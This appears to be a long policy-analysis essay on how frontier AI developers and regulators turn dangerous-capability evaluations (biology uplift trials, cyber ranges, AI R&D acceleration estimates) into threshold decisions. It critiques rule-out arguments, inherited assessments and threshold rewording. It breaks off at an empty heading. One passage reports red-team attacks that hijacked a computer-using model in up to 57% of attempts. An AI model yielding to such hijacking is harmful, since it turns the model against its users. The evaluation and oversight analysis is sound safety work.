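Researchers cannot legally or ethically stage the full biological harm that a test is meant to predict, and real events are too rare to wait for. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was 0.3%. If AI doubled a yearly risk of that size, the expected gap between outbreaks would fall from about 330 years to about 170, a change no one could detect in time to correct a test.

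The best reply is that evaluators can put an upper limit on the risk without observing the last stage. If a person must complete every stage, they are no more likely to complete the pathway than to complete its hardest stage. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 77 assisted novices finished the core laboratory tasks, and the 95% interval for that rate reaches about 13%. If those tasks are a necessary part of the pathway and no harder than the real ones, at most about 13% of similar people could complete the whole pathway with those models. The share would probably be lower, since they would also have to obtain materials and complete the later stages.

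This bound is useful and does not require a complete theory of "biological capability", but it depends heavily on attackers being "similar people". An attacker may have more than eight weeks, more motivation, relevant training or several colleagues. A different route may also avoid the difficult stage. To keep the bound, evaluators would have to test the stage with more capable users, look for alternative routes, and repeat both as models improve.

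The bound also applies to each person who tries, but the total risk depends on how many people try. If a model makes the task look achievable and ten times as many people attempt it with the same success rate, the expected number of successes rises tenfold. Uplift trials do not measure this effect, because the organisers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

Turning a bound on laboratory success into a probability of harm requires judgement. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did. The median forecast for a "human-caused" outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the estimated risk only slightly more than doubled even though the success rate was five times as high with models. This is partly to be expected, because "human-caused" outbreaks include laboratory accidents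 that have nothing to do with novices.

These forecasts are evidence of what informed people believe, but many of the same people had been wrong about the trial. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the assisted group to succeed, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who know laboratory work best, expected 40%. People with a record of accurate forecasting ("superforecasters") came closer, at 16%. Expertise was therefore a poor substitute for running the experiment, and no experiment will test the same experts' estimates of the later stages.

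Researchers can strengthen the proxies by testing them on harmless tasks whose outcomes they can observe. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by their features, measuring how similar the tasks are, and checking whether performance on one predicts performance on similar ones. Their example of a minimum standard is that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on tasks that were not used to fit the prediction. A proxy that meets this standard could still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. It may be good enough for choosing which models to study further, but it is weak support for ruling out a severe harm.

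METR's post identifies a shortage of people who can run trials like Hong and colleagues' as the main barrier to such studies. That trial required four people's full attention for more than a year. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the post puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research. As a result, even proxy measures are mostly missing for the actors who could do the most damage.

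## How developers turn results into threshold decisions

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs an argument that connects test scores to the real-world effect the threshold describes. System cards often leave parts of this argument unstated, but most such arguments follow one of four patterns. Writing out their premises makes it easier to see what the evidence would have to support.

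### Ruling out by low scores

When a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold because it did badly on tests, the argument runs:

1. A model at the threshold would do well on these tasks.
2. The testers brought out roughly the best performance the model can give.
3. The model did badly.
4. Therefore, the model is below the threshold.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise that a dangerous model would do well is usually the hardest to support, because it means that a model cannot be dangerous unless it can succeed on the tasks. Anthropic openly made such a claim in 2025 about a set of software-exploitation challenges. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that models without these skills were unlikely to conduct attacks alone or to give experts meaningful help, which made the challenges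 "effective rule-out evaluations".

A good rule-out test is easier than the real attack. A model that can't exploit a simple program probably can't break into a defended network, but exploiting the program doesn't show that a model could break into the network. The test therefore stops being useful once models pass it. The developer then needs harder tasks, but it is less obvious that a dangerous model would have to succeed at those.

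Some 2025 reports did not show low scores. Anthropic treated network attacks as key indicators of catastrophic risk, and Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. Two successes in four are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 93%. For three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of them. OpenAI ruled out dangerous cyber capability partly because its models did not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research model scored 70% on them, and OpenAI did not state what score would be sufficient.

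Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the older version. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the difference between their scores for the older version was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. When Google DeepMind recalculated its score on an AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

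Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved quickly. Such a model would usually fail if it had only one attempt, and a reader could easily mistake that failure for inability.

A rule-out argument can also fail when its conclusion is true. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts Meta's conclusion that the model had no dangerous cyber capability, but the low scores Meta relied on did not support that conclusion, and the same procedure could have missed a dangerous model.

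### What a safety case based on inability assumes

Engineers in fields such as aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, applies the idea to advanced AI. It describes arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, as well as arguments that rely on control measures or on the system's trustworthiness.

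Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer first lists the ways someone could use the model to cause unacceptable harm. It derives test tasks from each of these risk models, chooses the tools and other test conditions, and links the results back to the main claim. An outsider can therefore object to a particular step, for example by describing a kind of attack that none of the tasks represents.

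*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions behind such arguments, including complete threat modelling, valid test tasks and adequate elicitation. It proposes that regulators should require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and should halt development if the justification is inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions well.

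Developers can easily overlook the need for a complete threat model, which arises because they have to rule out every route to the harm. Suppose there are ten independent routes, and a developer is 95% confident about each that the model gives too little help to matter. The chance that the developer is right about all ten is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Dependence between the routes could raise this figure, but the calculation still leaves out any route the developer failed to list.

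### Treating a threshold as reached

When tests can't support a rule-out claim, the developer may act as though the model had reached the threshold:

1. The evidence does not exclude the possibility that the model has reached the threshold.
2. Unnecessary safeguards would cost much less than missing ones.
3. Therefore, the developer should apply the safeguards that the threshold requires.

OpenAI argued this way in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, as Stein-Perlman notes, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help.

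The conclusion concerns what to do and leaves open what the model can do. Suppose that safeguards would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model is dangerous, and cost 2 units whether it is dangerous or not. They are worth having whenever:

probability that the model is dangerous × 100 > 2

Safeguards are warranted if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. A reviewer who starts with an estimate of 20% should therefore want them even before seeing any test results. To go without them, a developer has to bring the estimate below 2%. In the earlier example, where a harmless model scores low 95% of the time, a low score does this only if the test misses fewer than about 8% of dangerous models.

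If the possible loss were 200 units, the dividing line would fall to 1%, and the test could miss only about 4% of dangerous models. Precaution therefore lowers the evidence needed to add safeguards, but not the evidence needed to go without them. A developer can't defend a weak rule-out claim by citing its decision to apply safeguards to another model on weak evidence.

Anthropic's decisions in May 2025 show the difference. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution but judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released with it, was below the threshold. It repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objects that this does not show Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. Opus 4 might itself have been above the threshold, so the case for Sonnet 4 had to depend on Sonnet 4's own results.

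Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that the company had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. The uncertainty in August was enough to justify the stronger controls, but the September classification needed positive evidence of what the model could do.

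Treating a model as having reached one threshold also does not settle whether it has reached the next. A developer that applies the safeguards for a "High" model, but not those for a "Critical" one, is still making a rule-out claim about "Critical", and a precautionary decision to treat the model as "High" does not support that claim.

### Inheriting an earlier model's assessment

Developers release new models often, and a full assessment is slow. They therefore sometimes rely on the assessment of an earlier model:

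1. The earlier model was below the threshold, or its risk was acceptable.
2. The new model is no more capable in any way that matters.
3. Nothing else that affects the risk has become worse.
4. Therefore, the earlier assessment also holds for the new model.

Anthropic used this argument in 2026 when it produced no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the comparison covers every relevant ability. An overall index is not enough, because a model that is weaker on average may still be stronger at the one task an attacker needs help with.

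The system card for Opus 4.8 reported that the model outperformed Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, one on getting past the screening of DNA orders and the other on predicting properties of RNA. Anthropic gave these results little weight, and they could be due to chance. A model that was truly weaker than its predecessor by one standard error on each of 12 independent tests would still score higher on about two of them. But screening is one of the main obstacles to obtaining a pathogen, so Anthropic would need to show that the lead on that test was noise or made no practical difference.

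The premise that nothing else has become worse was also doubtful. In tests where an attacker made up to 200 attempts to hijack the model while it operated a computer, the attacker succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on, compared with about 21% for Mythos Preview. This has little bearing on whether Opus 4.8 could help someone make a weapon, but it matters for the model's overall risk, which can't be determined by comparing capabilities alone.

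Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual increase in capability. Suppose each of five releases raises the odds of success on some dangerous task by 20%, and the developer judges each increase too small to need a new assessment. The odds will have risen by a factor of about 2.5 (1.2⁵). The commentator thezvi raises a similar worry about the alignment section of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which describes how the new model changes an existing set of arguments. He accepts Anthropic's conclusion for now, but fears that this format will let old arguments persist after they have stopped being credible. One remedy is to compare every new model with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small increases can't accumulate unnoticed.

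### When a threshold changes its wording

The assessment of Opus 4.8 was harder to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic had also rewritten CB-2, its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could help threat actors "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that would otherwise have to come from one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

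Anthropic described this as a clarification. At least one critic of the system card considers it a revision that raised the threshold, and points out that a model that falls short of the new threshold may still have reached the old one.

The two wordings describe different constructs. An uplift trial is the natural test of whether a model helps, because it measures how much better people do with the model than without it. To test whether the model can take an expert's place, the natural comparison is with world-leading specialists. A model that raised a team's chance of success from 10% to 20% by searching the literature and checking calculations would have helped the team a great deal, but the team might still need its specialist.

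Evidence gathered under one wording may therefore not support a conclusion under the other. A trial that found a doubling would be strong evidence for "help" but only weak evidence for "substitute". A finding that the model ranks below the best specialists would be relevant to the new wording but hardly to the old one, since a model can be worse than a specialist and still help.

Anthropic's description of the change as a clarification has some merit. Read literally, the old wording would cover even a library, since a library also helps threat actors, so assessors must always have had a more demanding standard in mind. If they had been asking all along whether a model could replace a rare expert, the new wording only made their practice explicit. Anthropic could support this by publishing how its staff applied the old wording. It could also apply both wordings to the same results for several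 models. If the two wordings led to different conclusions about any model, the change would be more than a clarification.

A developer can be right to change a threshold, since a vague one is hard to test. But when the developer revises the wording and assesses a new model at the same time, readers can't tell how much of a reassuring result comes from the model rather than the revision. Reporting the result under both wordings for at least one release would separate the two effects.

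### Overall expert judgement

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. No single result decided the matter, and the company relied on an overall judgement:

1. The tests, trials and expert opinions together give a certain picture of the model.
2. A model at the threshold would give a clearly different picture.
3. Therefore, the model is below the threshold.

Most of the evidence that thezvi quotes from the system card comes from an exercise in which people used the model in two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days,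 compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

These results suggest that the model helps substantially, but others are evidence against this. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

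The low feasibility scores are probably the best evidence here for a threshold about replacing world-leading specialists, because a plan that can't work is of little use however quickly someone writes it. The participants' statements are weaker evidence, because participants were reporting what they thought would have happened without the model, and only a group working without it could have tested that. The feasibility scores also depend on the participants and the product. Teams reported operational problems that were not necessarily due to the model, so a better interface might raise the scores without any change in the model's ability.

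Thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2, but asks what result would have changed it. This is the main difficulty with an overall judgement. If feasibility had risen to 5 while the estimated time saved had stayed the same, assessors might have disagreed about whether the threshold was crossed. An assessor who decides which results matter after seeing them can reach almost any conclusion in good faith. The same question applies to Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 can't conduct complete and autonomous cyber operations with newly developed attack methods. One of its exploitation benchmarks is essentially saturated, so it can no longer provide reassurance.

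A numerical cutoff would make the decision predictable, but it would give developers an incentive to stay just below it. A panel can instead list, before testing, the findings that would change its view, and then explain any departure from that list. Two panels could also judge the same evidence separately. How often they disagreed would show how much the conclusions depended on who made them.

### The dispute over the AI research threshold

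Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also includes a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model had not doubled the pace of its overall AI research progress. METR had published an estimate close to that level a few days before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers an investigation that ran from August to October. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public measure was the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. If a developer's best score rises by 10 points in one year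 and 19 in the next, its progress on the index has accelerated by a factor of 1.9.

That was METR's estimate for the period since October 2025, compared with the period before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Several other figures in the same debate measure different things.

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Factor |
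|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 system card, according to thezvi | Acceleration on Anthropic's index | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |
| METR, from the index | The same, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | Improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |
| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | Their own productivity with the strongest internal model | About 12 |

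The estimates from the index agree closely, so the dispute is mostly about what follows from them. Thezvi rightly argues that Anthropic could not rule out a factor of two when its interval extended to 2.28 and 32 of 100 refits of its statistical model gave 2 or more. The central estimate is 1.88, so the upper limit would have to be about 70% closer to it for the interval to exclude 2. The figures support the claim that acceleration was probably a little below two, which is much weaker than the claim that a factor of two can be ruled out.

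The index does not measure exactly what the system card's claim was about, however. That claim concerned acceleration from using AI, whereas the index shows acceleration from any cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a great deal of uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7:

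1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

For AI alone to double the pace, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25, since 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) = 1. Both confidence intervals include 2.25, so this narrower reading makes Anthropic's conclusion more likely but does not establish it.

Neither figure isolates the effect of Mythos 5.2. The index covers a year of progress, and Anthropic finished training the model only near the end of that year, so earlier models must have caused most of any acceleration due to AI. Thezvi adds that METR's figure included a later internal model, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an earlier one. But if weaker models had already brought Anthropic close to a doubling, a more capable successor used in the same way would probably contribute at least as much.

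METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae, METR thought that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the typical rate were 20% higher than in those years, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Because the index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, it may overstate progress on research problems with no clear answer.

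METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Readers can't fully check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

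### From busy researchers to faster progress

Anthropic had earlier relied partly on a survey in which its staff reported their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make, kept the objection about partial automation.

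Even an accurate survey would need a further inference, because experiments still take time and computing power, so doubling what each employee can do does not double a company's progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Ten times a fourfold gain would be a factor of 40, whereas the post guesses that making researchers' labour about five times as fast would be enough.

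The choice between these two conversions can determine the result. In October 2026, staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the strongest internal model. At face value, that is far above Redwood's level for a doubling of progress and far below Anthropic's. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers, so the polls can't show which conversion is right. Anyone who uses productivity figures to rule out a threshold still has to defend a conversion.

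More objective records have the same problem. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate is for an individual researcher and would still have to be converted into an estimate of the pace of progress.

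The evidence from research benchmarks had also been weak for some time. In November 2025 METR's Hjalmar Wijk noted that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation and that its heaviest users reported a median twofold speed-up. In a post reproduced by LessWrong user wunan, he wrote that the company had given very little evidence to rule out an imminent dramatic acceleration. He suspected that the self-reports were inflated, but they were part of Anthropic's published evidence and did not support its conclusion.

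### What Anthropic reported in August and November

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

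The public sentence might have been literally true and still misled readers. "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that the company was well below the threshold, whereas the private version left open whether the company had crossed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

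METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These positions are consistent because an early warning should come before the danger. A developer that assumes it is below the threshold because the risk is low loses the benefit of the warning.

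After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her comment appears in thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in an updated S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had determined it met the threshold. The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a certain degree of acceleration. The company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

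The system card and the share document can therefore both be correct, because the card concerned a model and the share document concerned a forecast. But a reader who saw only the card could have thought that Anthropic was below its threshold. The wording matters here as much as it did for CB-2, because if expected acceleration counts, tests of the current model alone cannot show that a company is below the threshold. The company also has to defend a forecast.

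### The charge against evaluation reports, and the replies

In 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that developers' reports mostly did not support their safety claims. He objected more to the missing explanations than to the scores. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company did not explain why it still judged the model to be below its threshold. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison, and concluded that the model did not consistently help people through the main bottlenecks. Neither company stated what results would have changed its conclusion.

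In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that its version of the LAB-Bench biology test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it omitted this caveat and reported only that the models were below the threshold.

One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post replied that very demanding standards may be justified, because the tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as remembering what happened over a long project. On this view, a model can beat experts on short questions and still be of limited use to an attacker. The laboratory trial in which models barely helped novices partly supports this view. But the view explains only why a high score need not mean danger, and the same commenter could not see why, in that case, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

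The most direct answer to the charge is a reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template. Developers who followed it would report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. This would supply much of what Stein-Perlman found missing. Full reporting lets outsiders find a faulty premise in a developer's argument, which is often impossible when the developer states only that a model is below the threshold. It does not make the argument sound, because a developer can fully report weak tests.

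A developer can also make a weaker claim that covers only the risk a model adds. In 2025 Meta assessed Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, and concluded that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 is similarly limited. Such comparisons can drift in the same way as inherited assessments, because each release becomes part of the ecosystem with which developers compare the next one.

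Anthropic's November 2026 guidance explicitly mentions construct validity, but it is about tests of propensity, so it does not address criticism of capability claims.

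## How regulators and outside evaluators use the results

Regulators, government institutes and outside reviewers often rely on scores that a developer produced. Under the testing *Standards*, they are score users and must justify any conclusion that goes beyond the developer's. Suppose a developer cites a 35% virology score to justify giving vetted laboratories access to a model, and a regulator later cites the same score to justify letting the developer publish the weights. The regulator's conclusion covers anyone who can download the weights, and nobody has shown that the score supports it.

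A body that did not run the test also has to establish whether the tested version is the one released, whether the test ran as described, and whether the developer left out any results, all of which the developer already knows. If a developer ran ten tests and reported only the six most reassuring results, all six scores could be accurate and still give a wrong overall picture.

### The EU Code and the Commission's powers

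The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the severe risks they pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and developers that do not sign it must show compliance by other means.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, explains that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Internal validity broadly means that the result is sound for the conditions of the test and not caused by a fault such as a broken grader. The guide describes external validity as whether results "generalise to real-world conditions". A result is reproducible if other people can repeat the test and get much the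 same answer.

These requirements concern the result itself, so describing a careful procedure would not satisfy them. The guide treats construct validity as a related but separate idea and does not include it among the three. A developer would struggle to show that a virology score applies to laboratory work without some explanation of what the score measures. But a developer might interpret external validity narrowly and show only that the score stays about the same when ordinary customers phrase the questions.

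In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or access to the model.

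The power to evaluate a model matters most for validity, because the Commission does not have to accept the developer's elicitation or choice of tasks. If it uses that power, it needs the same evidence for its own tests that it expects from developers. A weak test from a regulator could do more damage than one from a company, because people would reasonably trust it more.

### What the guidance asks evaluators to show

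The Network behind the July guide, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. The guide is not binding, but it addresses construct validity more directly than most official documents. Under the guide, evaluators should define what they are measuring before they run anything, justify their choice of tasks, and record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome. If the benchmark is only related, they should use threat models and subject expertise to build evidence for the connection.

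The guide also warns that evaluators who decide to automate grading tend to choose constructs that a machine can score easily, and may fail to measure the construct they care about. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

But the guide covers only automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out agent tasks, uplift trials and red-teaming, which supply much of the evidence for threshold decisions. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it will have a well-chosen benchmark and a reliable score but must decide without its help whether the score shows that a model is harmless.

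The Network's guide draws on NIST AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for three principles of test design: comparability, external validity and cost control. It also refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks. Of the three principles, only external validity concerns whether results hold outside the test. The guide gives the example of a customer-facing product, which should be tested under conditions that resemble ordinary use. A misuse test should instead reproduce an attacker's conditions, including repeated attempts, which conflicts with keeping costs down.

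*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include several frontier developers, describes three approaches. A relative assessment compares a new model with one already judged acceptable. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think stops people from causing harm. A threat simulation is an uplift trial that covers a long sequence of steps in a harmless version of the attack. Developers can start with the relative assessment, which requires the fewest resources, and move on to the others if the result is inconclusive.

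According to the Frontier Model Forum, a key consideration is whether tests "accurately measure the capabilities they claim to assess". The Forum's report gives sensible advice on how to achieve this but does not say how much evidence is enough, and it describes members' practice without binding them to it. Its advice on relative assessments is the weakest part. It favours benchmarks that correlate with broad ability, so that developers need not test every dangerous field exhaustively, but such correlations may largely reflect model size. The Forum acknowledges that two models can perform similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow, risky field.

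| Document | Force | Evidence that a test measures its construct | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | Partly required, through internal and external validity | Does not list construct validity among its three requirements |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Advice | Recommended for existing automated benchmarks | Interpretation of results, agent tasks and uplift trials |
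| NIST AI 800-2, as the Network applies it | Draft advice | Indirect, through the principle of external validity | Two of the three principles concern procedure and cost |
| Frontier Model Forum | Description of industry practice | Recommended, with no stated standard | Outside assessments and safeguards |

### Putting thresholds on a common scale

Even with better evidence for each test, a regulator could not easily compare developers, because they define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards at every developer. Developers could still set stricter thresholds.

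For misuse, they translate each threshold into expected yearly harm. For any type of attack, this is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The added risk from AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm becomes $96 million, so the model adds $46 million. The method then adjusts for who can use the model. If vetting users cut harmful exposure to a tenth of what public access would allow, the added harm would be $4.6 million. Releasing the weights could push the added harm above $46 million, since anyone could remove the safeguards.

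Anterola and colleagues use their own illustrative numbers to estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year. Keeping that total below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They acknowledge that these figures are uncertain. The underlying estimate of existing cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and nobody has measured how much vetting reduces exposure. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas their total includes many small frauds.

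### Why cyber has a usable indicator and biology does not

The floor needs a test that any auditor could run. Anterola and colleagues take three criteria from earlier work: the test should not be saturated, other groups should have validated it by replication, and it should be directly relevant to the risk. For cyber risk, they chose the UK institute's 32-step simulated network attack. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed the whole attack at least some of the time, in a fixed test set-up and using up to 100 million tokens (small units of text).

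Two releases in April 2026 show why a common floor might help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as "High" and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under it. The proposed floor would have applied to both models.

To avoid relying on a single lucky run, the proposed trigger requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. However, one success meets this requirement no matter how many attempts the model makes, because something that has happened cannot have had a probability of zero. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion", so the number of attempts largely determines which models trigger it. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time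 has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance so that a developer could not choose it to suit the result, but they do not settle on a number.

They say the cyber test also lacks independent replication and so does not fully meet their criteria. Its main advantage is that it covers a whole attack and lets an auditor observe success directly. No biology test does both. The Virology Capabilities Test is unsaturated, and several organisations use it, but it covers only one stage of the pathway. OpenAI acknowledges that its long written questions about biological threats are saturated. Anthropic's expert uplift trials cover more of the pathway, but other groups cannot repeat them.

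The uplift trials also show how hard it would be to apply a numerical trigger. Participants helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic published no confidence intervals for these small trials, so nobody can tell whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is below 2, or whether that model helped more than Opus 4.

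More fundamentally, biological estimates cannot be checked against a record of attacks. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to correct bad forecasts of attempts, success rates or damage. In biology, all three are expert judgements about events that have hardly ever happened. Even the structure of the calculation is uncertain. If an attacker has three independent ways past an obstacle, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Testing only one of them would greatly understate the chance of getting past the obstacle.

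Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological floor would need but do not propose one for current use. It would be based on higher success at the stages that now stop people, such as obtaining materials and delivery, because further gains in written knowledge might change little. A regulator could fund the missing measurements, but if it set a common biology score today, it could not give a developer a good reason for the number.

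For automated AI research, they instead look for the least demanding standard that the main developers' policies share. This floor is AI progress at five times the previous trend for at least three months. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice the previous trend, which is below the floor, although METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Such a floor would rule out only the most permissive policies, and a developer might come to treat it as the accepted standard.

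### What outside reviewers may see and publish

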